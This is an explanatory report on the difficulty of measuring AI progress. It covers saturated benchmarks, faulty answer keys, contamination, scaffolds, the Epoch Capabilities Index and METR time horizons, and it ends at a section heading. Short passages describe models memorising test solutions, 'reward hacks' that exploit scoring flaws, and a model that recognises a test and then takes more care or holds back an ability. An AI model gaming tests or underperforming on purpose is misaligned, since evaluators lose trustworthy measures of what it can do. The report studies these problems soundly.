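# Can AI capability gains be measured reliably when the tests keep breaking?

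## What a capability gain is and how a test stops measuring it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A tester gives each model the same tasks, checks the answers against a key or with a program, and reports the share that are correct. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and forecasters use them to project the technology's progress over the next year or two.

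A benchmark is saturated when top models score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them. This happened to MMLU, which was the standard benchmark for years. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with subjects from history to computer science, and random guessing earns 25%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. After that, AI companies stopped reporting MMLU scores.

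The usual remedy is a harder test. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) because models had scored above 90% on MMLU. HLE has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports a best score of 8% on the full set in early 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% in November 2026 with tools such as web search. Scores on HLE rose through most of its range in under two years.

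The models plainly got better. How much better, and whether they are now improving faster than before, are harder things to establish.

### Better, better by how much, and speeding up

To show that model B is better than model A, a test only has to rank them correctly. Measuring how much better B is also requires equal units, so that ten points represent the same gain in ability anywhere on the scale. Showing that progress is speeding up requires comparing this year's gain with last year's, so the units must also stay equal over time, even when testers replace one test with another.

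Lee describes a case where the evidence supported the first of these claims but not the others. METR, a research group in Berkeley, rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, about twice that of the previous leader, but with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 was clearly ahead, but nobody could tell by how much, so it was unclear whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

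Some decisions now depend on the most demanding claim. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes Anthropic's safety policy, in which one threshold applies if the company observes or expects double the rate of progress it would see without significant AI contributions to the research. The paper argues that checking such a threshold from outside requires a benchmark with enough years of scores to fit a trend and enough room for higher scores to stay useful, but few benchmarks have both.

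Even the ranking of two models can depend on what the test measures. In the score table on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 by 97.6% to 87.8% on a set of very hard mathematics problems but loses to it by 57.2% to 65.0% on HLE.

### The curve between ability and score

Equal units are hard to get because percentages bunch up at both ends. No model can score above 100%, however able it is. The standard way to describe this is the logistic curve. Let C stand for a model's capability and D for the difficulty of a question, on one common scale. The chance of a right answer is

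p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Each additional unit of capability raises that chance by less than the last, to 73%, then 88%, 95% and 98%.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies this curve to whole benchmarks, adding a term for how widely the difficulty of a benchmark's tasks varies. The paper is the basis for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number per model. The S-shape is an assumption, which the paper justifies mostly by its simplicity. Accuracy should rise roughly in a straight line with capability until a test becomes too easy or too hard, and an S-curve levels off smoothly at those extremes. Real scores also tend to follow roughly this shape over time and as computing power grows.

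Solving the formula for C − D gives ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of the score. If the curve is right, equal steps in log-odds are equal gains in capability. On a test of 100 equally hard questions, a rise from 50% to 73% is 1.0 unit of log-odds. A rise from 97% to 99% is 1.1 units, which is about the same gain, but it shows up as only two more correct answers.

If one model scores 97% on a 100-question test and another scores 99%, the two-question difference could easily be luck. The standard error of a score s on n questions is √(s(1 − s)/n), which is 1.7 points for the model at 97%. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is 2.0 points, as large as the difference itself. At the usual 95% confidence, a tester needs about 33 questions to tell 50% from 73% but about 375 to tell 97% from 99%, and the answer key has to be right on practically all of those 375.

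People also misread gains at the bottom of the curve. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, admits to this mistake in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He writes that a jump from 2% to 4% is the same "size" as one from 10% to 20%, but that he had been reading it as something like 10% to 12%. The log-odds support his comparison, since the first two jumps are 0.7 and 0.8 units and the last is only 0.2.

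### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) introduces an index of benchmark saturation. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get R. The index is e^(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top models become indistinguishable. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, which means the gap is less than about 0.6 of a standard error. Of 60 widely used language benchmarks, 29 met that threshold. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, adds that 14 of these were in the highest band.

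The figure of 29 is less certain than it looks. To keep a few very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, so a 2,500-question exam counts as if it had 50. This inflates the error and makes tests more likely to be rated "saturated". When they used the full number instead, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but fewer than one in five stayed in the same band. The index also measures how close the top models' scores are to each other, whether those scores are high or low. Five models stuck at about 20% would get a high value. The paper calls this stagnation rather than saturation, because a better kind of model could make the test useful again.

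Keeping the questions secret, a common safeguard, made little difference to saturation, but this is weak evidence because the sample had only four private benchmarks and 56 public ones. Tests written by experts took longer to saturate.

### Wrong answers in the key

A test's ceiling is often lower than 100%. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so, according to Lee, a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating, and every leading model since 2024 has scored between 88% and 93%.

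FrontierMath shows how long such errors can go unnoticed on a hard test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built it from original problems that take specialists hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, fixed 135 problems and dropped 12 more, together 42% of the original set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose after the correction and rankings stayed broadly similar.

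The errors may have misled Epoch AI too. It had earlier estimated that all the models of the day would level off below 70% on FrontierMath, however often it ran them, and took this as a rough limit on what they could reach. If a third of the answers were wrong, the limit was probably due in part to errors in the answer key.

The corrected test was not useful for long, and OpenAI calls it saturated. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has 43 problems, 41 of them private. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% is 40 out of 41, and Claude Fable 5.1's 87.8% is 36 out of 41. With scores this high, a gap of four problems is about 1.7 standard errors, less than the two usually required to call a difference statistically significant.

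### Contamination

Contamination means that test questions or answers reach a model before the test, through its training data or web access. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public code repositories, had both this problem and faulty marking. OpenAI published it in August 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026, explaining its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test explained the slow progress. It audited the tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the total, and found that the automatic checks rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. A model with perfect skill and no luck would therefore have scored about 84%, and a score well above that would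 have suggested that the model had memorized solutions.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that every leading model it tested could reproduce the reference fix or word-for-word details of the problem text for some tasks, a sign of memorisation. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept using the benchmark for a while but excluded tasks its model seemed to have memorised from its headline score. OpenAI recommended that everyone move to a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

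Access to the questions does not prove that a developer trained on them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see most of its problems, which has made people suspicious of its scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares scores on the material OpenAI had with scores on the material Epoch held back. On the easier tiers, OpenAI had all 290 problems, and Epoch held back only the solutions to 53 of them. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 42% of those 53 problems and 52% of the rest. On Tier 4, where Epoch held back 20 of the 48 problems along with their solutions, the model solved 55% of the hidden problems and 25% of the ones OpenAI could see. The two gaps run in opposite directions, and neither is statistically significant.

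Tests that allow web access need extra precautions because the model can look up answers. Anthropic says that when it tested Claude Mythos Preview on *Humanity's Last Exam*, it blocked websites that discuss the exam and had another model read every transcript. It marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had looked it up in such a source.

A stronger check is to write new questions after a model's training has ended. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original test and 39.0% on a new set of 20 flaws from June to August 2026. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% when it was allowed longer runs. Astra leads on both sets, but it is unclear how much of each model's drop comes from contamination. The new flaws may be harder, and OpenAI warns that some may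 be impossible to exploit under the test's rules.

### Scaffolds and effort

A language model on its own only produces text. To play a game or repair a program, it needs a scaffold, which is the software around the model, with its tools, memory, and limits on time and tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that developers use to measure a model's input and output. A model's test score therefore depends partly on its scaffold.

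A striking recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and their score depends partly on how many actions they use. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games to set a human baseline (the measured performance of people on the same tasks). ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best model score around the start of June 2026 was 1.5%. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9%.

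ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The 62.7% is from the foundation's Standard set-up, which is the same for every developer and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The 99.9% is from a "Provider Adapter", which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI's launch table lists the 99.9% alongside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In a footnote attached only to Astra's figure, OpenAI explains that it ran Astra with its own interface, which changes two settings "to better match real-world performance". Astra is far ahead of Sol's 7.8% either way, but the lead is 55 points with the Standard score and 92 with the Provider Adapter score.

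The higher number is reasonable because people who use Astra will use it with its maker's memory features, so a test without them understates the performance they get. The Standard figure is better for a trend line because older models were tested that way. ARC Prize has decided to publish both, with labels.

Scaffolds are one part of elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. Another part is setting how long the model reasons before it answers. On the Standard set-up, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. It scored 35.2% with no reasoning at all, which is higher than its low-effort score and hard to explain. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 also did worse on one coding benchmark at its top setting than at the next setting down. On that benchmark, Anthropic compared Fable at a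 very high setting with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium. OpenAI reports the best score a model reached at any effort level. Such a score is a lower bound on what the model can do, and the gap between the score and the model's true capability varies from model to model.

Refusals also make scores harder to interpret. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on HLE in one independent test and still scored 53%. OpenAI's table lists the model at 63.8% on the same exam, with tools.

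The rise on HLE from 8% to 74.2% compares early-2025 models without tools to Fable 5.2 with them. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview both ways, and its scores of 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them allow a rough correction. In log-odds, tools added 0.3 units, compared with 3.5 for the whole rise. Most of the gain is therefore real, unless tools would have helped the early models far more than they helped Mythos Preview.

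### Training for the test, and recognising it

A developer can also train a model on material that resembles a test without using its questions. This raises the score but may not improve the model's ability on other work, and outsiders can rarely see it happening. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises this suspicion about ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached roughly 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and the paper leaves open whether this was better abstract reasoning or a growing fit to the format of the puzzles.

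Later results can support either reading. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 72% on ARC-AGI-2 when it set the then-record of 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3, which looks like skill that did not carry over. But ARC-AGI-3 is a different kind of task, with exploration instead of fixed puzzles, and Astra nearly completed it within months. OpenAI says in a footnote that the changes to its set-up "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but outsiders cannot check this claim from public evidence.

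A model may also recognise that it is being tested, because test questions are tidy and self-contained, with one checkable answer. If it then behaves differently, its score may be a poor guide to ordinary use. The score might be too high because the model takes more care in a test, or too low because it holds back an ability that it would use elsewhere. Adding more questions does not help, because the distortion is the same in all of them.

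### How short a test's life can be

In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Across the forecasts he scored, superforecasters (people with strong records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

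Epoch corrected FrontierMath between the forecast and the result, so the two numbers are based on different answer keys. But the correction cannot explain the miss, because a model at 94% would still have scored a little over 50% even if it had got no credit for any problem that Epoch later corrected.

Forecasts are sometimes accurate. Epoch AI found that in another survey the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The logistic curve helps explain why forecasters can be accurate one year and wrong the next. A steady gain in capability raises the score fastest in the middle of the curve, so a test on which models have just reached 40% may soon stop being useful.

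Epoch already has a successor to Tier 4. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open in August 2026, and gives each AI system $300 per problem to prove or disprove them in a form that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%). It scored 97.6% on Tier 4, but neither score indicates how much harder the new test is.

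## Indices that join old tests to new ones

Testers cannot use GPT-6 Astra's scores of 97.6% and 3% on the two FrontierMath tests to measure how much harder one test is than the other, because both scores lie on the flat ends of the logistic curve. They could measure this with a model that has middling scores on both tests. Once testers know the difference in difficulty between an old test and its successor, they can keep using one scale after everybody has stopped running the old test.

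Suppose both tests follow the logistic curve with a slope of 1. Model A scores 88% on the old test, which puts its capability 2 units above that test's difficulty, since ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2. It scores 27% on the new test, which puts it 1 unit below that test's difficulty. The new test is therefore 3 units harder. Model B comes out later, takes only the new test and scores 62%. That puts it half a unit above the new test's difficulty, so B is 1.5 units more capable than A. On the old test, B would have scored 97%, only 9 percentage points more than A.

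Errors in the scores carry over into the link between the tests. Suppose the old test's answer key is wrong on 5 of its 100 questions, so correct solutions to those questions earn nothing. Model A then got its 88 marks from 95 sound questions, a success rate of 92.6%. That puts A 2.5 units above the old test, and the new test is actually 3.5 units harder than the old one. The comparison of A with B still holds because both took the new test, but comparisons that depend on the link are distorted. For example, an older model that scored 50% on the old test appears to be 3.5 units behind B but is actually 3.9 behind.

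The error grows quickly near the ceiling. If A had scored 94% on the old test, the same five wrong answers would have moved the link by 1.8 units, which is more than the gap between A and B.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes links of this kind among dozens of benchmarks at once. It uses item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of test-takers together from the scores. The theory comes from educational testing, where examiners wanted to compare students who had sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

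expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ECI and D is the difficulty of a whole benchmark. The slope, α, is how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, the forerunner of ARC-AGI-2, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. To go from a score of 20% to 80%, a model's ECI has to rise by about 35 points on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that would take two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

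The index estimates benchmark difficulties from models' scores. For the original version, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. A least-squares fit, with a small penalty on extreme values, found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The current index joins 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses a Bayesian fit, which gives each model a range of plausible values, and Epoch publishes the average of that range with a 90% interval.

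The scores do not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so both have to be chosen. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling all these values and halving the slopes. The original version gave WinoGrande, an old and easy language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The current index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Because the zero point is arbitrary, these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

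Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. This rule excludes models with too little usable evidence, but the method can fail if models reach near-perfect scores on tests too quickly. OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3 jumped from 7.8% to 99.9% between one model and the next. Few models will ever score between 10% and 90% on such a test, so it cannot link many of them. The tasks that anchor a scale need to separate models for much longer than that.

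The formula also describes each model with a single number. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* explains that this works because scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated. The correlation is imperfect, however, and the predictions in *A Rosetta Stone* accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Adding a few hard programming tests to the index would therefore favour Anthropic's models, even if no model had changed.

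Some of the scores come from the developers, who may publish only their best results or train their models with particular benchmarks in mind. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI counters selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are flattering. These steps do not correct for training aimed at the benchmarks, and Epoch accepts that the index may therefore overrate some models.

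### Current readings

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. The first were OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set a record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the earlier, non-reasoning models.

Extending the trend line beyond the data gives about 165 for early September 2026 and 168 for mid-November. The actual records were higher. In the 11 November issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 and the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra, at 169. The trend implied a 90% range of 164 to 174 for a new record at that date, so Fable 5.2 is at the very top of the range.

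Two records in a row above the trend line may mean that progress has sped up again. Scores rose from 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June to 174 for Fable 5.2 in November, a rate of about 28 points a year, twice the trend. But the 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, so the rate could be anywhere from 20 to 35 points a year, even before counting the uncertainty in Fable 5.2's score. Five months is too short to tell whether progress has sped up.

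Old scores also change, because Epoch refits the whole index as new results come in. In June, ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 161 points to 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September the refitted scores were 162.5 and 161.7. Shifts of this size hardly affect a two-year trend, but they are larger than the one-point lead reported in June. The two models' uncertainty intervals also overlap almost completely.

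The scale is least certain at the top. By the formula, a model at 174 should score 99.8% on ARC-AGI, so that test can no longer separate it from other leading models. Their ranking then depends on the newest and hardest tests, on which few models have scored well. *A Rosetta Stone* warns that the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests. If so, a model that does well on them is rated too highly until other models catch up and the fit has better data.

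### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which is the time humans take to complete tasks that a model is estimated to have a 50% chance of finishing. Epoch built the other two, one from several mathematics tests and one from WeirdML.

For each measure, Epoch compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to only the early results, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another result and repeated the process. This is a better test than comparing how closely the curves fit past results, because a flexible curve can fit old data well and still forecast badly.

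The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed an acceleration. A pair of straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models, forecast all three best. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the non-reasoning models. Several curves that bend steadily upward forecast nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate, and progress may not have switched from one constant speed to another.

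WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Epoch suggests the test's unusual rules may be the reason. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

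The three measures that did show a speed-up consist mostly of programming and mathematics. A computer can check whether a program runs or an answer is right, so developers can reward a model automatically for each success and repeat this on a huge scale, a method known as reinforcement learning. Automatic checking also makes such tests easy to mark. Because developers can improve their models fastest on the kinds of task that are easiest to test, an index made of these tasks will tend to exaggerate how fast AI is improving at everything else. Epoch cautions that there may not have been the same speed-up on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

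The three measures are also not fully independent. FrontierMath is part of both the ECI and the mathematics index, and the time horizon relies heavily on software tasks. Their agreement is good evidence that models began to improve faster at checkable technical work, but much weaker evidence of a general acceleration.

### Whether the units are equal

All these comparisons of speed depend on equal units, which the benchmark scores cannot establish. To see why, replace C with a new measure of capability, c = 2^(C/5), and replace D with d = 2^(D/5). The formula becomes

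expected score = c^k / (c^k + d^k), with k = 5α / ln 2

and it predicts exactly the same score as before for every model on every benchmark. On the old measure, the best models gain 14 points a year, which is linear growth. On the new one, they become seven times as capable every year, which is exponential growth. No benchmark result could ever favour one description over the other.

The new measure behaves much like the time horizon, so it is more than a mathematical trick. According to Epoch AI, when the index launched, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. *A Rosetta Stone* likewise found that its capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The straight line on Epoch's chart and the exponential curve on METR's therefore largely show the same progress on different scales.

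Taking either scale literally can lead to strange conclusions. If each extra hour of time horizon were an equal gain in capability, Claude Opus 4.6 would have been as big an advance as all earlier AI progress combined, because its time horizon was about twice the previous leader's. On the ECI, Opus 4.6 did not set a record, scoring 155.0 when GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 155.1 and had been released two months earlier.

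Better statistics would solve only part of the problem. The ECI's units depend on the assumption that all benchmarks follow logistic curves that differ only in position and steepness. If each benchmark's curve could have its own shape, the scores would determine little more than the order of the models. If testers instead selected only tests with the same slope, one unit would always mean the same change in the log-odds of a right answer, whether the test was easy or hard. But the unit would still measure skill at answering test questions, and one more unit could help a laboratory or a law firm a lot at one point on the scale and negligibly at another.

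Epoch grants some of this in its FAQ. It calls the scale linear, meaning that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it, but adds that other things people care about need not rise in a straight line with the ECI. It also says that the number of points gained per year means nothing by itself, but that a change in that number indicates faster or slower progress. This last claim depends on the scale's units being equal.

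Any reasonable rescaling doesn't change the order of the models or the date when one first passed a given level. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini reached about 137 in September 2024, and the first non-reasoning model to match it, GPT-4.5, came out five months later, in February 2025. That gap is the same whether capability is measured as C or c, though both models' scores are still uncertain.

Rates of improvement can also be compared, as long as they are measured at the same score. Suppose one developer's models are improving by 10 points a year when they reach a score of 150, and another's by 20. Stretching the scale around 150 multiplies both rates by the same factor, so the second developer is improving twice as fast on every smooth version of the scale.

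The comparison of 14 points a year with 6 does not meet this condition. The non-reasoning records ran from about 126 to 138, and the reasoning records from about 137 to 162. If a point above 137 represents less than half as much ability as a point below it, the same data are consistent with no acceleration. The estimated 1.9-fold speed-up on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, has the same weakness, because the newer models score higher than the older ones.

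The change in 2024 was abrupt, which is the best reply to this sceptic. A smooth rescaling turns a straight line into a gentle curve, but it cannot produce a sudden jump followed by a new rate of improvement. For the scale to account for both, it would have to bend sharply at exactly the level where reasoning models appeared.

The break in 2024 could plausibly come from the tests, which were changing at about the same time. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and HLE followed in early 2025, on either side of the first reasoning models. If the newer tests separate models in a way that the shared logistic shape does not capture, a change in the tests could appear in the fit as a change in the speed of progress. WeirdML, a single test, showed no break. That would be expected if the mixture of tests caused the break, but it would also be expected if Epoch is right about WeirdML's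 unusual rules. A real jump in 2024 still seems more likely, given how far o1-mini was ahead of its contemporaries, but the claim that progress then became two or three times as fast is much less secure.

### An index that changes its tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, takes a simpler approach. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on the tests the company currently considers most useful, with no estimate of how hard those tests are. When a hard test replaces an easy one, every model's score falls.

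The scores that Artificial Analysis published in 2026 show how confusing this can be:

| Index version | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (9 June) | 64.9 | – | – | – | – |
| 4.1 (16 June) | 60 | – | – | – | – |
| 4.1.1 (1 September) | 62 | 66 | 63 | 61 | – |
| 4.3 (later in September) | 50 | 53 | 51 | 47 | 53 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on its index the day the model was released in June. A week later, a new version of the index gave the same model 60. In September its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 53, about 12 points below Fable 5's release-day score. But Fable 5.1 scored higher than Fable 5 on both versions of the index that included the two models. It led by 66 to 62 on 1 September, and by 53 to 50 after the index changed again that month.

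The same thing had happened before. VentureBeat reported that top models scored 50 or below when version 4.0 came out in January. On a plot of the best published scores, AI would have appeared to improve from 50 to 65 by June and then fall back to 53 in September.

Artificial Analysis had good reasons for the changes. Version 4.1 dropped a test of instruction-following because it was saturated. When it announced version 4.2, the company said that GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was also saturated, and that it had corrected errors in another test's answer key. It also raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40% to make the index harder for developers to game. It had held back updates to keep the index stable during several major launches, but decided that models were now improving too quickly to wait for the next full version.

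Replacing one test accounts for a good part of the drop. Fable 5.1 scored 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, and 52.0% on the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. The test has a weight of 10%, so the swap alone took about 4 points off the model's total. In log-odds, the new test was 2.3 units harder for this model, but the scaffold also changed, so not all of the difference comes from the tasks.

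According to Artificial Analysis's version history, none of the ten tests in the January index remained in its original form by November. This hardly matters to someone choosing between the models on sale today, because the company scores them all on the current version. But the published totals can't be used to track progress unless someone links the versions.

Four models have scores from both before and after the September changes, which allows a rough link between old and new scores. Their scores fell by 12, 12, 13 and 14 points, and their order stayed the same. GPT-6 Astra's 53 on version 4.3 therefore corresponds to about 66 on version 4.1.1, level with the record Fable 5.1 set on that version. The estimate is reasonable for Astra because all four models are close to it in ability. A much weaker model might have lost far more or far fewer points, and its loss can't be estimated from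 these four.

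## Measuring AI by how long a task takes a person

Points on an index have no meaning outside that index. METR's time horizon instead uses a familiar unit, the working time of a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, based on the finding that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. Models seemed to have most of the skills needed for single steps but struggled to string many steps together.

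A model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person two hours. This doesn't necessarily mean the model can work alone for two hours, though the name is easy to read that way. When the model succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the person.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first pays people to do the tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models and try to finish as fast as they can. Each task has a definite goal, and a program can check the result.

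About four people usually attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. For example, times of 1, 2 and 8 hours give 2.5 hours instead of 3.7. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR had no valid human times for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

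METR then chooses a scaffold for each model, adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model about six times on every task in the main set. Reviewers check the runs for "reward hacks", in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty:

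p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's 50% horizon. The slope, b, is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. METR uses natural logarithms, so its own slope is b divided by 0.69. The fit finds the h and b that make the model's successes and failures most likely. Each task counts for less if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

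The same curve gives the 80% horizon. A success rate of 80% means log-odds of ln 4, or 1.39. If the slope is 0.6 per doubling, the task has to be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, or one-fifth as long. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours therefore has an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours.

For some models the drop is larger. Alexander Barry's research note for METR on modelling choices implies that Claude Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon of 12 hours. That corresponds to a slope of about 0.4.

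The 80% figure comes from a curve that two numbers fully describe, so it is not a separate measurement. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, points out in a note for METR that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks it rarely solves. Kwa also explains that METR reports no 99% horizon because measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no scoring errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

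### What an even chance means in practice

A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to the next. When METR tested GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

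Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If each run succeeded independently with the probability the curve predicts, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. So when a model fails a task, running it again often won't help, because something other than length makes that task hard for it.

The human times also depend on who does the tasks and what help they have. The people METR times have never seen the code before, so their times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer. Somebody who knows the project would be faster. Kwa adds in a note for METR that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster too. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the method to another benchmark, notes that METR let people use language models on the RE-Bench tasks, a small group of AI research problems. Without that help, they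 would have taken longer, and the models' horizons would have been higher.

Horizons also vary between kinds of work. Kwa reports that they are about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. On one set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between the models' success rate and a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours the job takes, and Kwa does not know why.

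### How models outgrew the tasks

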